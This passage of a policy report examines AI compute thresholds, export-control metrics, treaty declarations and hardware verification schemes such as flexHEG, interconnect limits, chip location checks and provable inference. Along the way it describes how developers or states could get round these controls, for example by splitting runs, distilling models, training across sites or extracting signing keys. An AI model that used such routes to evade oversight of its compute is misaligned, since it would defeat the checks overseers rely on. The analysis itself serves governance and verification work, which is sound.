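So far, though, this is copying rather than lock-in. Nobody has shown that a state wanted a better threshold but kept 10²⁶ because others used it. New York was also able to change its law quickly. About three months after the governor signed the original, an amendment replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

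### How quickly the number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Suppose a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it requires 10²⁶ / *gᵗ*. The table shows the effect of different values of *g*. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to train a model with that capability in 100 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. Today that would take about 29,000 chips.

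| *g* | FLOP after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Chips after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | about 900 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | about 120 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | about 4 |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of *g*. It compared how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so *g* could be from 1.8 to 5.3. A value of 6 is just outside this range, but later work by the research institute Epoch AI, which compared models' benchmark scores, also produced higher estimates.

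Even with a *g* in the middle of this range, a threshold that was right when treaty talks began could be badly out of date when they ended. Negotiators spent about two and a half years on the CTBT. Over that time, a *g* of 3 reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 16, and a *g* of 6 by a factor of about 88.

However, the rate of progress isn't constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the gains that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress had been much slower for small models than people had assumed. If that remains true, *g* should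 shrink as smaller runs become able to achieve a capability, and the four-chip figure in the table is probably far too pessimistic.

Other factors could raise or lower *g*. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws in software, may fall at a different rate. AI systems that help with research could speed up algorithmic progress. A treaty could slow it if, like the proposed agreement on superintelligence, it restricted some AI research as well as the scale of training. A fixed timetable of reductions is also risky because we can't predict from an average when the next big improvement will come.

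### Should the number go up or down?

The drift calculation implies that a threshold should fall over time. But much of the political pressure is to raise it, because chips become cheaper and more companies can afford a run of any given size. At $2 an hour per H100, and with the same assumption about useful work, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million.

In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, written by the AI company Anthropic, that would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that it would eventually cover startups far from the frontier. He is probably right that a fixed 10²⁵ threshold would cover more and more companies, but whether that is a mistake depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to regulate only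 the few most advanced developers should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability should fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve.

California's law leans towards the first aim. The Department of Technology must recommend definitions that fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The Legislature also found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary. The European text is less clear. If the Commission wants to track a capability, algorithmic improvements would be a reason to lower the threshold, but if it wants to track the frontier, more efficient hardware could be a reason to raise it.

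*Beyond the Threshold*, a proposal on an online forum, would avoid repeated amendments by tying the threshold to the most capable publicly known model, for example at two orders of magnitude from it. If that model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold were a hundred times lower, it would be 5 × 10²⁴. When the leading model took ten times more compute, the threshold would rise tenfold and no longer cover some models that regulators had been watching, even though those models would be no safer than before. The threshold would therefore track the frontier rather than a particular danger. Setting it would also require knowing how much compute the leading developer had used, which companies often keep secret.

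The leading model doesn't always take the most compute, either. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI had apparently put more of its effort into improving a smaller model after its initial training. A threshold indexed to the leading model's compute would have fallen while capability rose. Epoch expected later models to need more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

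### Where training FLOP stops tracking capability

Developers can add capability in several ways that a count of one training run's FLOP captures poorly or misses, as GPT-5 illustrates. Raising or lowering the threshold cannot solve this problem.

Reasoning at run time is the clearest case. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more. This computation happens after training, so two users of the same model can get quite different capabilities from it depending on how much computation they use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that developers now combine models with other software, or "scaffolding", and that the risks increasingly come from the scaffolding and the computing power used to run the system. It warns that rules based on training compute may quickly become outdated.

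Reinforcement learning is easier to include. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful methods more likely. California and New York count this computation towards their thresholds of 10²⁶ operations. But the common rule of thumb for total computation, six times parameters times tokens, no longer works, because generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, and the developer may generate many attempts and train on only some of them. An inspector would need to know how many attempts the model made, as well as how much text it trained on.

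In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested this in 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model. The model solved 47% of the problems on a mathematics competition when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and about 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. The small model in effect benefited from the compute used to create R1. California's definition counts the compute a developer uses on "a preceding foundation model" that it modifies, but doesn't mention the compute used for a separate model whose outputs become training data.

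When training is spread over many sites, total FLOP is still as good a measure of the model as before, but it is harder to establish because all the parts have to be found and added up. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American thresholds. The run showed that the method works, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could secretly carry out a training run more than a thousand times larger in the same way.

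Run-time reasoning and distillation are therefore the stronger reasons to doubt that compute is the right quantity to measure. They weaken a compute threshold even if inspectors can count every operation in every declared run.

### Export controls changed their metric twice

American export controls on computers have had the same problem for decades. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking the limit, so the government raised it repeatedly, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002. Congress had given itself time to review each change, which slowed the increases but didn't stop them.

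Raising the limit didn't stop buyers from linking many small computers into a powerful one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to vector processors, the kind then common in specialised supercomputers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty exporting countries, also uses this metric. The metric suited weapons simulations, which need precise numbers. But AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the metric is a poor measure of an AI chip's performance.

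When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, it therefore needed another metric. The new rule covered a chip only if it exceeded a limit on processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed test and used "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers being processed. It also added a limit on performance relative to chip area.

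The government corrected its mistake in a year, but by then Chinese companies had bought many of the chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, another chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rule. The new metric stopped further sales but did not recover the chips already in China, so even a quick revision can come too late.

In the latest change, in November 2026, the United States restricted remote access to chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will give Chinese entities access to more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would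 take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. The rule applies whatever the customer uses the chips for, which avoids the question of what counts as a training run but also covers ordinary commercial use.

These cases are evidence against technical lock-in, because officials replaced both numbers and metrics when they stopped working. But one government could make most of these changes by issuing a new rule, without the agreement of the country the rule targeted. Changing a treaty with China would require China's agreement.

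### Training compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that FLOP is an imperfect measure of risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as one of the best available ways to identify potentially dangerous models and trigger further scrutiny. On this view, a threshold only has to narrow down which models to examine, and tests of the models themselves can come afterwards.

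Starting with compute has good practical justifications. A developer can estimate the FLOP before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and the estimate costs very little compared with the run. Large runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders have a chance of noticing them. Under California's law, the Department of Technology must consider, for any new definition, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. Compute does better on both criteria than a capability test, so the update procedure favours keeping compute as the measure.

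If a filter misses a dangerous model, that model never undergoes the later tests, which is a more serious mistake than giving the developer of a harmless model some unnecessary paperwork. Algorithmic progress and distillation make such misses more common. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, although the Commission first has to learn that such a model exists. The California and New York laws have no equivalent.

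The EU's compute threshold is easy to revise on paper, but nobody has used the procedure to change the 10²⁵ figure. Revision is harder in California and New York, where each change needs a vote by legislators who will hear from the affected companies.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a possible agreement that is a useful test case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and could not carry out such a run unmonitored. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. The agreement would be meant to warn each side of what the other was doing, not to cap capabilities. Daley thinks this plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become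 a lasting monopoly.

Training compute is a better measure for this agreement than for a ban on dangerous models. A large training run is a visible industrial operation that produces evidence before the model is finished, and the parties only want to know whether one is happening. Daley calls the run "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". He also says it can't be a permanent indicator, because reasoning at run time can add capabilities without a new training run. The parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

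Daley does not settle how the parties would change the threshold. The secretariat could handle some revisions, but others would alter what each side had agreed to reveal.

| Revision | Effect on the parties | Would they need to renegotiate? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new chip model to the covered list | More equipment of a familiar kind to track | No, if the treaty defines covered chips by performance |
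| Raise the number | Fewer runs to declare | Probably not, if both still get enough warning |
| Lower the number a little | More runs to declare, mostly in data centres already under monitoring | No, if they agreed on limits in advance |
| Lower it a hundredfold or more | Monitoring reaches small companies and universities | Yes |
| Add together the parts of a run at several sites | New records, and possibly new countries | Only if other countries have to join |
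| Count computation at run time | Monitoring reaches everyday commercial, military and intelligence work | Yes |
| Replace FLOP with tests of capability | Inspectors need access to the models | Yes |

Even the smaller changes to the threshold are only partly technical. Daley warns that monitoring can expose secrets, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how a laboratory organises its training. A lower threshold means more declarations and therefore more exposure. It may also affect the two sides unequally. If one country's developers train mostly in a few enormous runs and the other's in many medium-sized ones, a lower threshold adds far more declarations for the second, much as a lower significant quantity for plutonium would mean more work for some plants than for others. The second country could reasonably object even if everyone agreed that algorithms had improved.

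Daley also expects arguments about when an advance in efficiency makes the threshold obsolete, some of them from opponents who want the agreement to fail. Writing a formula into the treaty would not end these arguments, because the parties would dispute the value of *g*. Only the developers have good data on *g* for runs of the size that matters most, and they have commercial reasons to keep that data secret.

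An agreed range would at least postpone the dispute. If the parties let the secretariat lower a 10²⁶ threshold as far as 10²⁵, the threshold could keep tracking a fixed capability for about two years at a *g* of 3, or one year and three months at a *g* of 6. A wider range would last longer, but each government would have to accept at the start that monitoring might later extend to much smaller data centres.

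## Can verification hardware for AI chips be ready in time without fixing the rules in advance?

An agreement like the one Daley describes needs trustworthy records of what AI chips have been doing. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to a chip that can report or restrict its use, could produce those records. The more secure kinds take years to develop.

*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a mechanism called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip would check the chip's activity against agreed rules, which authorised parties could later change. The processor could then sign a certificate that the chip had followed the rules, so the owner would not have to show inspectors the model or its training data. A secure enclosure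 would protect the hardware from tampering.

### Four ways to add verification to AI chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes, which differ mainly in how much of the existing hardware they leave alone.

| Route | How soon | Security | What it could later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Best | Almost anything the chip does; it could also block forbidden uses |
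| Retrofitted parts | Roughly 1 to 3 years | Good, if an enclosure stops anyone bypassing the part | Whatever the part's connections let it see |
| Firmware | Sooner than new hardware, with the manufacturer's help | Moderate | Activity visible to the reprogrammed component; it could also require regular renewal of a licence |
| Software | Soonest | Weak against a state that has the chips in its hands | Which code and data ran, but it can't stop the chip running something else |

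A processor built into the main chip can read signals that never leave the chip, which makes them hard to falsify. But the chipmaker has to cooperate, and the processor can't be added to chips already sold.

Retrofitting avoids both problems. A company could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot or replace the network interface controller (NIC), the part that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Petrie and Aarne think the NIC is the most promising component for outside developers to modify, and outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They aim to have the enclosure ready within one to three years. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Retrofitting's main weakness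 is that an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

The position of a retrofitted part also limits which rules it can enforce. A NIC handles traffic between servers, so it is well placed to monitor training spread over thousands of chips. It can monitor much less of a model that runs inside one server, unless it can also read the chip's memory. When Petrie and Aarne were writing, Nvidia's confidential computing feature, designed to protect customers' data, hindered this kind of verification by blocking other companies' devices from reading that memory, although Nvidia could change the feature.

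Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip's components. Many devices accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so this route also depends on the manufacturer. Someone with physical access to a device can sometimes defeat the signature check.

The software route uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a record of the code and data loaded into it. Petrie and Aarne think this may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They don't expect it to withstand a capable state, but suggest using it while engineers develop something better.

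### Why the built-in route takes so long

The estimate for built-in features adds two periods. Chipmakers would first need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. Older chips would then have to drop out of use. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI figures suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

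The timeline is measured from when a chipmaker begins serious work. If that had happened in April 2025, when the study came out, chips with the feature would have displaced chips without it between the end of 2028 and early 2033. A start in December 2026 would move those dates to August 2030 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might keep using the same hardware afterwards. By their most optimistic estimates, starting immediately would have put the first suitable chips on sale in 2026, but unmodified chips would have remained useful for frontier work for more than two years after that. Covering most chips by 2027 would therefore have required a retrofit, firmware or software.

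The tools available in late 2026 are closest to the software route. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting held that May, describes confidential computing features in some current AI chips that can prove to an outsider that nobody has tampered with the code running on them. Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so a design change begun now would have to wait for a later generation.

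The second part of the estimate is the time new chips would take to displace those already in use. It may be too short for a treaty, because chips too old for frontier work can still train smaller models, which become more capable as algorithms improve. Petrie and Aarne add that displacement would take longer if growth in computing power slowed. Governments could speed it up by paying owners to retire old chips, but this would mean scrapping expensive equipment that still worked.

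### Limiting the links between chips

Some mechanisms are quicker to deploy because they do less, but these tend to be designed around an assumption about what the treaty will prohibit. One example is a limit on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. Scher and Thiergart consider letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

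The method works because text is tiny compared with the data that training produces. Chips that train a model together must share gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of gradients at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. A link carrying one megabyte a second would take more than two days to send it. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each.

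Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. Inspectors would not have to see any code. Those are considerable advantages for a treaty between rivals.

But the limit is useful only while large training runs need fast links. Scher and Thiergart name progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification, and researchers are developing ways to train with less communication between sites. Reinforcement learning is also a problem, because much of it consists of generating text, which the limit deliberately allows. A restricted group of chips could generate attempted solutions to problems and send them slowly to another group to train on.

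A bandwidth limit would also do little if the parties later decided to restrict how powerful models are run day to day. Washington was able to drop the connection-speed test from its 2022 export rule after a year, but a treaty that relied on slow connections would leave inspectors with thousands of modified installations and no quick replacement.

### Counting FLOP in hardware

FlexHEG could also count the FLOP in a training run directly. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor logs the operations on its own chip. When that chip sends data to another, the log goes with it, and the receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log.

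Each chip needs a separate entry in the log to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is very little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

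A developer might still present one large run as several smaller ones. The design therefore either requires an auditor to approve large amounts of incoming data or imposes a delay before a run can use the data. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the chips stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a new run must wait three months before building on the last one. They calculate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. That minimum is slightly high, since ten runs need only nine waits, or 27 months, though the training also takes time.

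The mechanism assumes that the training run is the right thing to limit. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would be trainable under the cap before the developer had finished the ten runs. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that the log could miss work on outputs that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem.

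Negotiators might not choose a FLOP cap. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples of other rules that the United States and China might agree on, such as requiring developers to keep their models' written reasoning in a form that people can monitor, register each system during and after training, and get approval before using it, even internally. A FLOP counter could help show whether a developer had registered every large run, but it could not show whether people could monitor a model's reasoning.

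A FLOP cap is easier to abandon than a bandwidth limit because the guarantee processor runs general-purpose code and could run a different check over the same connections to the chip. The greater danger is that designers will leave out a connection because counting FLOP doesn't require it.

### Location checks and export controls

Chip location is the one area where a government may soon require a mechanism by law. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the key as the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

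American lawmakers want these checks mainly to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require location verification, make chipmakers report credible evidence of diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

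The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version she describes allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so chipmakers would not have to adopt a single technical design.

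Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. Just before its chief executive testified to the Senate in December, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track where processors are so that the US government can audit them. Industry objections to a mechanism are therefore weak evidence that it is impossible, although software is the least secure way to implement one.

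Location checks show whether a chip is in a country forbidden by export controls, but not who is using it or for what. A Chinese company can rent a chip in a third country without moving it, which the US rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, notes that the rule can apply even to chips that a data centre already has. A location check on those chips would show no change.

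A treaty would still benefit from location data, because inspectors need to know where the chips are before they can check how anyone uses them. But China has already objected to tracked chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

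China's objection makes sense, though its distrust may also have served its aim of reducing its dependence on American chips. An American law would create the checks, an American company would supply them, and their purpose would be to keep chips out of China. If negotiators later proposed the same feature for a treaty, Beijing would have good reason to see it as a disguised export control. The parties to the Trilateral Initiative dealt with similar distrust by building their plutonium instrument together.

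The American checks would also cover few of the chips that matter for verifying China's compliance. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the company has stopped shipping China the H200, the most advanced chip the US government had allowed it to sell there. A US law can't put tracking into chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. Negotiators would need a second mechanism for those, and China would probably insist that American chips use it too.

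So far this is only a risk of lock-in, since no treaty talks have failed over tracked chips. The obstacle would also be more political than technical. Engineers could replace the software fairly easily, but the suspicion it had caused might carry over to the new software.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A treaty might let companies deploy only approved models, and inspectors would then need to know which model was answering users. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for this purpose that uses cryptography rather than special hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. It can then attach a proof to a reply, and anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

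Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that preparing the model took 39 minutes and would cover about 16 million requests. It also reports that each proof for a 1,024-token request took up about 19 megabytes and that checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

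Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needed for the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing a prompt. Models process prompts more efficiently than they write replies, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that mostly generates text.

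Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could typically bear an extra cost of 1 to 2%, rising to 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support. Proving every reply would cost far more than that. Inspectors could instead pick a random sample of replies to be proved after the company had sent them. If proving a reply costs 72 times as much as producing it normally, proving one in every 1,500 would add about 5%.

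Engineers may be able to reduce the proof's cost. The harder problem is that the proof applies to a version of the model that uses only integers, while companies normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. Small differences in rounding can change which token gets the highest score, and once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

Ticong reports a comparison of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices, in which no reply matched at every position. The two versions could still be very similar, even though an honest company would fail an exact test. If each token had a 99% chance of matching, a 500-token reply would match throughout less than 1% of the time. FlashProve can accept some deviations from the integer model's first choice, but the proof then doesn't establish how the company generated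 the text.

To use FlashProve's exact check, a company would therefore have to serve the integer version. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other restrictions. The model must be a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, and the model must always pick its highest-scoring token instead of choosing randomly among likely ones. A treaty that required these proofs today would regulate how companies build and run their models, even if its stated rule were only that they use approved ones.

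Newer research suggests that writing those restrictions into a treaty would be a mistake. *Sable* (2026), also from November, describes a system that covers random token selection, though it still uses integers and its main proof reveals some information about the computation. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to prove replies from ordinary floating-point software. The method checks a random sample of the computation and accepts results within the expected rounding error.

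Song's approach has a different weakness. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Reducing both tolerances to 10% would make the proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation. Song is an independent researcher, and the complete proofs so far are for models much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, so these claims need independent testing. Even so, within a month of FlashProve's release, Song had made a serious attempt to remove its most awkward requirement.

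Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research artifact that it does not maintain, and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. Companies have their own reasons to develop this kind of tool, such as detecting tampering on their servers. They might therefore keep improving such tools without a treaty, but they would design them for their own customers. A proof that one reply came from an approved model does not show what the company's other chips are doing.

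### Six layers instead of one mechanism

All these mechanisms look less risky if a treaty doesn't depend on any one of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent layers:

1. Security features inside AI chips
2. Network taps that copy the data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure things such as power use
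4. Programmes for whistleblowers
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. Several incomplete layers can also make up for each other's gaps. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. The parties could also drop a layer that became obsolete without losing the whole system.

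Network taps and sensors also solve part of the lead-time problem because they can be added to existing chips, although the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They avoid some of the difficulty of trusting a foreign chipmaker, which Baker and colleagues consider a severe challenge for built-in features. If both sides inspect the monitoring device, they can treat the chip as untrusted.

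Many different rules require the same evidence. Inspectors first need to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the agreement requires. A system that preserves this evidence would leave more choices open than one that records only a FLOP total. Seismologists working on the nuclear test ban took a similar approach when they began exchanging full recordings as well as short lists of measurements. But the fuller evidence includes a developer's most valuable secrets, so it needs much stronger protection.

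The layers differ more in equipment than in scope, because Baker and colleagues designed all six to monitor large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. If a dangerous model needed only a few dozen chips, the taps and sensors could all miss it for the same reason, and the 87.5% calculation would no longer apply. Baker and colleagues also say that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the chip-based and external layers until research advances substantially.

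The verification layers that rely on people depend much less on guessing the treaty's terms. An engineer can report a violation of almost any rule, including one that nobody had thought of when the whistleblower programme began. Such programmes are also quick to set up. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports would give the Commerce Department 120 days to open a secure reporting platform. But their effectiveness is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a government determined to cheat would choose those people carefully.

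Physical inspection is another option that needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They emphasise that more access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so negotiators without secure chips would still have a verification method to offer. However, each country would have to let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive data centres, which chip-based verification is supposed to avoid.

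## How far do modular and upgradeable designs reduce the risk?

FlexHEG is a proposed tamper-protected processor that would sit beside an AI chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments could install this hardware first, then choose the rules it verifies and revise them later. If this worked, correcting a bad rule would require new software but no new chips. But much would then depend on who could change the software.

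### How flexHEG's rules would change

Petrie and Aarne adapt the signature check for ordinary firmware so that several parties, each with its own secret key, have to sign:

1. Engineers write the new rules as firmware, and each party that approves them adds its own signature.
2. The guarantee processor calculates a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. It checks each signature against the hash and a list of authorised parties, and ignores duplicates and strangers.
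4. If at least *k* of the *n* authorised parties have signed, it accepts the update.

Suppose five governments hold one key each and an update needs four signatures. No single government can then impose a rule or block one.

The number of signatures required can depend on the size of the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a set range. For example, three signatures might be enough to move a compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, while a rule about running finished models would need four.

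An update can also change the approval rule, so a sixth government could join without anyone replacing a chip. But four governments could use an update to remove the fifth, unless changing the list of approving governments required all five signatures.

A signed update takes effect only if the operator installs it. Keeping the old version is harmless if the chips only issue certificates, because each certificate shows which rules the chip was following. If the chips are supposed to enforce the rules, an operator could avoid a new rule by not updating. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version allowed, and the guarantee processor stops the chip if the licence has run out or the firmware is too old. With three-month licences, an operator could put off a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences spread new rules faster but make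 more work for operators. The chips need no internet connection, since an operator can bring licences in by hand or through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction.

### Vetoes and hostages

Powerful governments would probably not accept a system in which others could outvote them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion volume, expect each major power to demand enough votes to block an update alone, so they focus on a simpler arrangement in which a few major states or blocs must all sign every update. Blocking an update alone takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or two in the example above, not the *n* − *k* that Aarne and Petrie give.

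Requiring unanimity protects each government from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the government least worried about the risk block any new rule. A veto is even more powerful when firmware expires, because a government that had found a secret way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and wait for everyone else's chips to shut down.

Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current rules when they can't agree on new ones. If one approver's signature were enough, a government could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Requiring a majority would make this harder. But with only three blocs, any two could still threaten to withhold the extension from the third.

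These are ordinary problems of treaty-making. A single approver could veto a new rule under this version of flexHEG, just as a single party can veto a new monitoring technology under the CTBT. Updateable chips remove the technical difficulty of changing a rule, so they would help most where governments agree on a better rule and the equipment is the only obstacle.

### Updates every ten minutes

David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, wants updates to be much faster. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) suggested that new policies might reach the chips every ten minutes or so. Authorities could then respond to an AI emergency by, for example, blocking a type of computation that had just turned out to be dangerous.

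Governments can't negotiate in ten minutes, so they would have to agree beforehand on who could act and in what circumstances. Acting that quickly also leaves little time to find mistakes. A chip receiving a rule set every ten minutes would get about 52,600 a year. If it had to stop whenever a rule set failed to arrive, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would interrupt it about five times a year.

His case for changing the approval rule is more relevant to lock-in. One country or a small group could control the updates at first and later share that control with others, without producing new hardware. Governments could then keep negotiating during the years it takes to design and distribute the chips.

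This path should work better among allies than among rivals. A government that joined later would rely on chips made before it had any part in overseeing production. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions of flexHEG to be improvised and doubt that other countries would accept them in the long term. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. China has objected to tracking features in American chips, so it would probably ask for new hardware as well as a key.

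### Flexibility against commitment

An upgradeable design gives weaker assurance than a fixed one because its rules can change. A government might accept a device that counts large training runs but reject one that could later monitor its intelligence agencies. Soviet negotiators raised a similar objection in 1959, when they refused to let new data be used to reopen a design they had already accepted.

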